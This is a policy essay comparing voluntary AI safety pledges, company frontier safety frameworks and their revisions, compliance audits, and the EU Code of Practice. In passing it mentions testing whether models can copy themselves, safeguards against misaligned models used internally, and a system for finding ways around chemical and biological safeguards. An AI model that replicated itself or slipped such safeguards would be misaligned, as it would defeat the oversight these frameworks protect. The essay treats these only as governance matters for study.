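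The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the September signatories, instead compares each new model with the company's own best model. This brings in companies that trail the leaders, but the text also adds qualifiers. Companies need to consider the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and both red-teaming and information sharing must be consistent with "contractual obligations". Companies negotiate their own contracts, so they have some control over the size of that exception.

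### The Seoul text

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. This deadline is the closest thing to a rule in either the Seoul or the White House commitments, because anyone can check whether a company published its framework on time. The companies also reaffirmed the White House commitments, but in one long sentence that leaves out the list of risks to test for and most of the required contents of public reports.

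Most of what the Seoul commitments add to the White House ones concerns thresholds. Under paragraph II, companies agree to set out the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to check whether their models have reached it. Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise in either text. "In the extreme", companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

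The commitment is firmly worded, but the company sets the threshold, assesses the model against it and decides whether the mitigations work. A company that never publishes a threshold has none to breach. The drafters tried to limit this freedom. Companies should explain their thresholds and give concrete examples, they should take advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold. The UK government also announced that 27 nations had agreed to work on shared thresholds, which could have supplied the missing common wording.

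The promise is weaker still because another clause lets companies change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", provided that they explain the changes publicly. The promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV, so a company could argue that it may drop even that promise if it publishes its reasons.

Paragraph VII requires public transparency about these commitments, except where disclosure would increase the danger or reveal "sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". This exception is narrower than a blanket protection for trade secrets, because the company has to weigh its commercial interest against the public's. But the company makes that judgment itself, in private, and doesn't have to give anyone a record of the result. Companies "should still" give trusted actors, such as their home governments, the details they withhold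 from the public, though again only "as appropriate", a phrase that appears four times in the document.

### What "before and during training" could mean

One of those four appearances qualifies a promise to assess risks "before and during training". Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, combined this promise with paragraph VII and listed eight items that a company could disclose before it starts a large training run.

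| What the company would share | What others could do with it | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training | Keep testers available for the finished model | Public or government, after weighing commercial harm |
| Expected computing power | See whether the model will cross a legal threshold | Public or government, after weighing commercial harm |
| Description of the training data | Check for biological sequences, which could signal dangerous abilities | Public or government, after weighing commercial harm |
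| Expected capabilities, and how close they are to a threshold | Prepare for new risks | Public or government, after weighing commercial harm |
| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Judge whether the company would notice a surprise | Public, without details that help attackers |
| Location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster | Confirm that nobody is training a model in secret | Public where safe; full details to government |
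| Security measures | Help protect the model from theft and sabotage | Public assurance that security is adequate; details to government |
| Who will test the model, with what support and for how many weeks | Compare the plan with what happened | Public |

Some of the items help to verify others. The computing power, data and length of training together suggest roughly how capable a model should be, so people would question a company that forecast a modest model from an enormous training run. Similarly, if a company announces a testing plan that gives an outside group eight weeks with the model, and the group gets one, everybody can see the difference.

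Belfield answers the obvious objections fairly well. The burden is small because companies already hold all this information, and disclosing it costs very little compared with the training run. Disclosure to the public or a government, rather than privately to a few rivals, shouldn't raise problems under competition law. Clusters are also becoming so large that outsiders can often find them from satellite images. The commercial exception is a harder problem, because Belfield's list makes the duty to disclose precise but leaves the exception open. On five of the eight items, Belfield says that the benefits and drawbacks of publication must be weighed against each other, which adds little to paragraph VII.

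None of the sixteen companies agreed to this list. A company that disclosed all eight items and one that disclosed none could both claim to have done what was "appropriate".

### Scoring the White House signatories

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough audit of the White House pledges. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the text, and scored all 16 signatories using only what they had published about themselves by the end of 2024. Where the text was vague, the researchers had to supply criteria. For instance, a company "empowers" its trust and safety team if it identifies the team and its documents show that the team has adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection met this criterion.

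OpenAI scored highest overall with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). The average was 53 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Two of the researchers independently scored every company using a shared rubric. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team then settled the rest. About half of the final scores were passes, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers therefore got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Diver proposed a similar exercise for measuring how clear a rule is. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements to ambiguous wording and uneven documentation by the companies.

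A zero in this audit means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only commitment 6 requires companies to publish much about their conduct. The problem is worst for the security of model weights, where the average score was 17 percent in the paper's summary and 23 percent in its tables, which score the software company Palantir differently. A company may have excellent security and good reasons not to describe it. It may also have few weights to protect, and Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for giving the same commitments to companies with such different businesses.

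The scoring of bug bounties is arguably too strict. The White House text lets a company either offer new bounties or prizes, or include AI systems in an existing programme. The audit awards a separate point for each, so a company that did only one scored 50 percent despite keeping the promise as written. The published average for this commitment is 34 percent, but half of the companies did at least one of the two. The watermarking average of 92 percent is too high, because companies that made no audio or images generally passed by default. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 percent.

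Other reviewers read the bounty clause differently. On the first anniversary of the pledges, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, thought OpenAI had failed to meet the commitment because its programme excluded problems with its models. A few months later, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks. Its practices may have changed in between, but Stein-Perlman also thought the wording was so vague that a bounty excluding many model problems "arguably complies".

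Companies judged their own compliance generously. Meta said it had fulfilled the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the audit counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce cited a bug bounty without saying that it covered AI systems.

### Did companies keep the precise promises more often?

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Their data allow a rough test of whether such precision helps. Excluding the four watermarking indicators, which most companies passed by default, 26 indicators remain. Thirteen of these cover things an outsider with access could check: testing for every listed risk, belonging to a forum, running an insider-threat programme, limiting access to weights, offering bounties (two indicators) and including specific information in public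 reports (seven). The other thirteen depend on vaguer words, such as "advance", "support" and "work toward".

Companies passed 51 percent of the precise indicators and 43 percent of the loose ones. But all sixteen companies passed two of the precise indicators, reporting what their models can do and belonging to a forum. Without those two, the pass rate for precise indicators is also 43 percent. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, had 55 passes out of 78 on both the precise and the loose indicators. Someone else might sort the indicators differently, but these results provide no evidence that companies kept precise promises much more often.

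The scores don't show that precision is useless either, because they also reflect cost, visibility and lenient grading of vague promises. A report on a model's capabilities helps to market it, while a serious insider-threat programme is expensive and wins few customers. Several of the precise promises concern security that companies have reasons to keep secret, so their compliance can be hard to see. The audit also made vague promises easier to pass by giving credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

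Comparing promises about the same activity removes some of these differences. Eight companies had outside experts red-team their models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the areas listed in the White House text. Because that list includes whether models can copy themselves, Transformer could report that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor. This exchange would not have happened if the companies had promised only to test for "national security concerns".

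The White House text, however, does not specify how long or how thoroughly a company must test. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week and that, according to a whistleblower, staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Even if all of this is true, OpenAI did some red-teaming, and the text set no minimum.

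It is also hard to know how much of the good conduct resulted from the pledges. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent, although both groups had more than a year to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), which summarises a check by MIT Technology Review, reports progress on red-teaming and watermarks but says it is unclear what the commitments changed. Without a record of what each company did before it signed, nobody can tell which of the promised practices it was already following.

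### The Seoul signatories and the Gemini dispute

Compliance with the Seoul deadline was easier to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes published frameworks from ten of the sixteen original signatories. When METR compiled it, Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI on its own devices. Of the four companies that joined after the summit, Magic and Nvidia had also published frameworks.

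Publishing a document did not necessarily fulfil the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies when the deadline passed and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled all the components. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group also judged every company's risk thresholds to be vague and incomplete. These grades are one organisation's opinion of quality, and METR stresses that listing a framework does not mean endorsing its substance.

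Companies have had more trouble with promises about outside testing. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, before Seoul, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

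The best-documented dispute concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company made freely available on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information about safety testing. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics saw this as a breach of both the White House and the Seoul commitments. Google, which had described the release as "experimental", told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It published the safety report on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model.

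Whether Google broke its promise depends on which provision one applies. The White House text requires a report on every "significant" public release but doesn't say when. Google could argue that the report was therefore never late, or that an experimental release wasn't yet a significant one, though the second argument is hard to accept for a model that anyone could use. Paragraph I of the Seoul text requires an assessment before deployment, and Google said it had done one.

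Google had the most difficulty with paragraph VIII, which requires a company to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models. A company may involve no outsiders, but it has to say so. When journalists asked whether British or American government bodies had tested the model, Google didn't answer. It later added a mention of outside testers to the report without naming them. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accused Google of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I but "explicitly" violating paragraph VIII. The wording of paragraph VIII was narrower, so critics could treat compliance as a yes-or-no question of fact.

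That August, PauseAI (2025) published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians called the release a "troubling breach of trust". Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's institute (by then renamed the AI Security Institute), had checked Gemini 2.5. This reply answered at least part of the question, but it came five months after the release. Paragraph VIII has no deadline either, and the only pressure on Google was publicity.

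The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model is much harder to test from outside, but companies have since retreated from similar promises of their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. The panel of seven outside reviewers included several prominent advocates of caution and based its grades mostly on public documents. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. The Seoul text, however, gives companies wide freedom to make such changes if they explain them.

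### The case for pledges like these

The strongest point in the pledges' favour is speed. In July 2023, no American statute dealt with the risks of frontier models, and the White House got seven companies to agree to commitments without waiting for Congress. It presented the pledges as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), likewise called them valuable provided that they led to regulation.

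Voluntary commitments can also cover companies in different countries more easily than statutes can. The sixteen original Seoul signatories came from six countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates, and no legislature could have bound them all. But the drafters attracted this range of signatories partly by letting each company choose its own thresholds, so the same text may forbid different levels of risk for different companies. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that large groups of states similarly weaken a treaty until everyone can sign.

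Pledges are also useful as drafts of future law. Several people told Transformer that pledges let policymakers see prototypes of a policy in action. The audits, for example, exposed missing deadlines, overlapping options in the bounty clause and wording that two readers couldn't agree on. A legislature that copied the White House text without reading the audits would repeat these errors.

But a pledge can make a company look responsible without changing anything, and a government that has announced one may feel less urgency about passing a law. Ee and O'Brien asked at the outset whether the White House commitments would be a building block for regulation or a blocker. Companies "intend" the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but the text doesn't specify whose regulations count or who decides whether they cover the same issues. A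 company could argue that a state law on public reports had ended its federal pledge on the security of model weights.

Such an argument would be weak, but no court or regulator has the job of rejecting it. Wang and colleagues note that the pledges formally survived when President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI in January 2025, because they had never depended on the order. By then the companies were doing most of the detailed drafting, writing the frameworks they had promised in Seoul and choosing the thresholds that the governments had left undefined.

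## 2023 to 2026: company frameworks built on capability thresholds

The frameworks that companies promised in Seoul are built on conditional commitments. If a model can do X, the company must have safeguards Y in place before it takes step Z. X is the capability threshold. For example, X might be the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, Y a set of protections against misuse, and Z the model's release to customers.

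A developer can commit to having safeguard Y in place if a model reaches capability X. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can accept the same commitment, because it requires little until a model reaches X. It also gives a developer that expects to reach X next year a reason to start building Y now. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR, popularised the name "if-then commitments" in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

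METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025 and checks them for nine elements.

| Element | Companies with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
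| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company had a written process for changing its policy, but four had no conditions for halting development. Only six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42) had all nine elements. The element most often missing was thorough capability testing, which is very important to an if-then commitment because a company that tests a model half-heartedly may never learn that the model has reached the threshold.

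### Three descriptions of help for a novice

Most of these policies have a threshold for biological weapons, so the table compares how they word it. It uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI has since supplemented with a Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance. For Google DeepMind's framework, it uses version 3.0 as METR quotes it.

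| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Anyone with a "basic relevant technical background" | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Uplift" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
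| Compared with what | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| Help to do what | Make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could be catastrophic | Create known biological or chemical threats | Develop, prepare or carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack |

Suppose a model raises the share of biology graduates who can produce a known toxin in a trial from 5 to 10 percent, but gives no help with spreading it. Help with creating the toxin is enough under OpenAI's wording, but assessors could disagree about whether the help is "meaningful". One could cite the doubling, while another could point out that 90 percent of the graduates still failed. An assessor using Anthropic's wording would probably place the model below the threshold, because it doesn't help anyone deploy the weapon.

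Applying Google DeepMind's wording requires a forecast of attacks as well as a test of the model. Suppose a model raises a group's chance of making the toxin from 5% to 10%, and each group that makes it kills 1,000 people. If ten groups attempt an attack in the next decade, the model raises expected deaths from 500 to 1,000. If only one group tries, expected deaths rise from 50 to 100. The laboratory results are identical in both cases, so two assessors who agree about the model could still disagree about whether it meets the threshold because they expect different numbers of attacks.

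OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline is the best piece of drafting in the table. If assessors compared each new model with those already on the market, a company could release a series of slightly more helpful models, each adding little to the one before. Measuring against 2021 prevents this. Anthropic sets a similar baseline for its threshold on novel weapons (a world with only the best models of 2023), but none for its threshold on novices.

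The companies also mean different things by severe harm. OpenAI defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and explicitly declines to adopt a statutory definition. Their lists of dangers differ too. OpenAI has thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's table of thresholds doesn't include cyberattacks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

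Frameworks also differ in what they require after a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before external deployment at its High level, and during development at its more dangerous Critical level. In April 2025 it had not yet specified any Critical safeguards, so it wrote that it would "halt further development" of a model that reached Critical until it had. This default is unusually strict because the company can't continue development if it leaves its own text unfinished. But OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

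### Who decides that a model has crossed

OpenAI begins with automated tests. For each one, it sets in advance a score that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. The finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The committee then recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The later dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex involved one of the safeguards listed for High cybersecurity capability, protection against misaligned models in large-scale internal use.

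Judgement is useful here because a test may contain errors, or a model may have seen the answers in training. Microsoft likewise defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible, though METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. But OpenAI's wording gives the committee the same freedom to declare a model safe despite high scores as to declare it dangerous despite low ones, and only the first helps the company release it. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions, which at least gives outsiders something to dispute.

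Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a number but still requires judgement. Under the policy, the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI capabilities are improving at double the earlier rate. For the doubling to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect" it, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

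In February 2026 the policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, but even this wording was ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers could have taken it to mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and that the company meant the rate of progress.

The difference is large. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double that rate, one year brings two years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

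In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that speeding up researchers' work speeds up algorithmic progress by less, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In her simple model, the required increase in research labour is the square of the increase in algorithmic progress. She puts the increase in algorithmic progress at two to three times, which implies that researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Under the productivity reading, twice as fast would have been enough, and Anthropic would have passed its threshold long ago, since its staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

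METR and Anthropic still reached different verdicts under the clarified wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unredacted version of the report and other private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares that review with Anthropic's statements, including the prospectus for its stock market listing.

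| Date, 2026 | Assessor | What they assessed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic | Progress up to mid-July | Acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 5 November | METR | The same period | Plausibly crossed; the private figures imply a factor of 1.97 |
| 6 November | Cotra | Progress up to October, from METR's public report | Apparently crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic | One model, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not crossed, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
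| 10 November | Anthropic | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress | Crossed |

The assessments differ partly because they cover different dates and subjects, and Zinner is right that Anthropic's two November statements can both be true. The assessors also disagreed less than the table suggests, since most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. But the measured factor of 1.97 is so close to the threshold of 2 that the result depends on the qualifiers. The final verdict depends on the word "expect", and outsiders can't repeat that assessment because Anthropic has not published which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

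A threshold that depended only on observed progress would trigger safeguards too late, because the research that caused faster progress is already over by the time the change appears on a benchmark. Including forecasts in the threshold is meant to prevent this delay, but it makes the company's private forecasts the deciding evidence.

Another gap is that the threshold can depend on Anthropic's overall rate of progress, while several of the resulting duties apply to individual models. Those duties cover a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that "crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D". If Anthropic has crossed the threshold because of its overall pace, but its newest released model has not, it is unclear which model is highly capable. The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

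### When a competitor goes ahead

A developer that holds back while its rivals continue may lose customers without making anyone safer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written clauses for this problem, but with opposite defaults.

OpenAI may lower its own requirements only if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

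These conditions do limit OpenAI, and an outsider can check whether it made an announcement. But they set a low minimum for safeguards. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 1, OpenAI could drop to 2 and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

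A competitor's conduct can also matter without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. The group could conclude that a rival's model has already made a certain danger common, and that OpenAI's safeguards are therefore good enough. On that reading, OpenAI would not have to make an announcement, because it would not have adjusted anything.

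Anthropic's strictest commitments apply only when its competitors are far behind or can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. If Anthropic has or is about to develop a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of their own, it will match or exceed their risk reduction, delaying if necessary.

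Neither duty applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, which is presumably the situation that worries people most. In that case, Anthropic promises only to make a "significant effort" to adopt a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is comparable, and that promise doesn't require any delay. The duties also apply only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence, and the company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

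### One promise from 2023 to 2026

These clauses replaced a much simpler promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the original 2023 policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeats the sentence word for word. The 2026 rewrite removed it, and its nearest equivalent is the duty that applies when Anthropic is in the lead.

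| Part of the promise | 2024 and 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model capable of causing catastrophic harm | A highly capable model, plus clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one |
| Act | "Not to train or deploy" | "Delay AI development and deployment as needed" |
| What permits the company to proceed | Measures in place that keep risks "below acceptable levels" | A "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" |
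| When the duty ends | No end stated | When Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |

The old promise applied regardless of what other companies did, though it was imprecise because Anthropic decided what was acceptable. The new policy still lists safeguards for dangerous levels of capability, in a column headed "our plan as a company". The column beside it gives more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

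Its reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief executive also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he favours slowing it down.

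Anthropic writes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the old promise and added an exception for cases where a rival was confirmed to be careless, as OpenAI did. One defence of the broader change is that a company may rarely be able to confirm what its rivals are doing internally, so a narrow exception might be useless when it was needed. That would justify a lower standard of proof, but it doesn't obviously justify making the duty depend on proof that rivals are absent or careful.

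In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still prefers honesty about constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice". That preference is reasonable when a company already expects to break a promise, but abandoning the promise openly doesn't protect anyone either.

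Under the rewrite, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must obtain an outside review if a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks that other developers create anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, must both approve the report.

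Anthropic also sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and some are very precise. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards that matched or beat all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the company recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing its system with bounties run between April and September. A regulator would welcome a duty worded this precisely, but Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments". In the terms that Abbott and colleagues use for treaties, Anthropic added precision in an area where it had already reduced obligation.

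Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei described the company's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral". The pause is consistent with the policy, which has always left Anthropic free to pause, as the company made clear in April. Because the policy leaves that choice to Anthropic, nobody could use it to require the pause or to make it last.

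### Revision by the company that made the promise

The economic case for change clauses assumes that a regulator or other independent body revises the rule, but in a company framework, the company bound by the rule revises it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and log what changed. It doesn't have to give advance notice, and it may change a threshold that a model is about to cross. Anthropic had issued nine versions by July 2026, five of them in less than five months. The threshold for automated research had five wordings between October 2024 and July 2026.

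The public log is valuable, because it lets outsiders see what each revision did. Some changes simply clear up ambiguities. Others narrow a duty in a few words:

- In May 2025, Anthropic's standard for protecting model weights excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revised standard excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic's reason was that biological misuse is more likely to come from many users getting around safeguards than from a stolen model.
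- The novice threshold in 2025 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By July 2026 it covered only chemical and biological weapons, and only those "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".
- A more advanced threshold in 2025 concerned models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. By July 2026 a model had to replace scarce, world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon, with possible consequences on the scale of COVID-19. Anthropic said that its May 2026 revision of this threshold better tracked the threat; Mowshowitz objected that the new wording was narrower.
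- Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance could read them. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

Each reason is plausible by itself. An independent body might have accepted all of them, but nobody outside the company had to be persuaded.

The first revision is the most instructive about precision in commitments. The 2023 policy required tests every three months, the use of 1 percent of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, and a sixfold buffer between tested models and dangerous ones. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, omitted some basic techniques, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded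 that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. The new version allowed six months between tests and replaced the 1 percent figure and the buffer with general requirements.

Anthropic argued that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests and that the science couldn't support a precise buffer. Both claims are believable, and a bad rule is worth changing. But the company could report being three days late only because it had set a specific deadline, and removing numbers like that made it harder to tell when it had fallen short.

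### Grading the frameworks

METR's count of common elements predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and doesn't measure the quality of those elements. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, tried to measure quality by grading twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so companies could have improved considerably by copying one another.

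Those low scores partly reflect demanding criteria, which favour numerical limits on acceptable risk. Such limits are common in industries with long accident records, but they are much harder to justify for an AI catastrophe, which has never happened. The grades also apply to documents, so a company could score well with an excellent framework that it didn't follow.

Reviews of what companies do under their frameworks provide more direct evidence of conduct. METR (2026) used additional private material to examine the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion but found that the evidence in the report was not enough to establish it. A checklist would have recorded that Anthropic published a risk assessment and obtained an outside review, but would have missed this weakness. But such a review depends on the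 access that the company grants. For the November review, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published, although METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

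## 2025 to 2026: the European Code of Practice

METR could read Anthropic's unredacted risk report because Anthropic agreed to show it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand such documents from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and to fine a company that refuses. The duties it enforces come in layers, each worded more precisely than the last.

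Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article covers a model trained with more than 10^25 operations unless its provider can show that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, finished in July 2025, explains what a company can do to meet these duties. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains ten commitments divided into measures, and two other chapters cover transparency and copyright. Technical standards from the European standards bodies should eventually replace the Code.

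Incident reporting illustrates the difference. The Act requires reports "without undue delay". Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report once it learns that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. If these deadlines were in the Act, changing one would require a vote in the European Parliament and the agreement of the member states. The AI Office can organise a revision of the Code without either.

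### What a signature buys

Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself, because only the Act creates legal duties. Article 55 makes it easier for signatories to prove that they have met those duties, by letting them rely on the Code until the EU recognises a technical standard on the same subject. The benefit is limited, since the Code's objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A recognised standard will offer more, because the law will presume that a company following it complies with the duties the standard covers.

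A company that doesn't sign the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Suppose Example Labs signs, Other Labs does not, and both hire the same outside testers. Example Labs can show that it did what the Code's appendix on external evaluation requires. Other Labs has to explain why its testing satisfies a statutory duty to "assess and mitigate" risk, and the Commission may disagree even if the testing was identical.

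In practice, the Code may also become the standard for judging companies that rejected it. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU, so this is a practitioner's reading and not an official statement. But a company that follows a different method will probably have to explain how that method compares with the Code.

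Article 101 also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the size of a fine. This appears to favor lower fines for signatories, though the Commission could also impose a higher fine on a company that broke its commitments.

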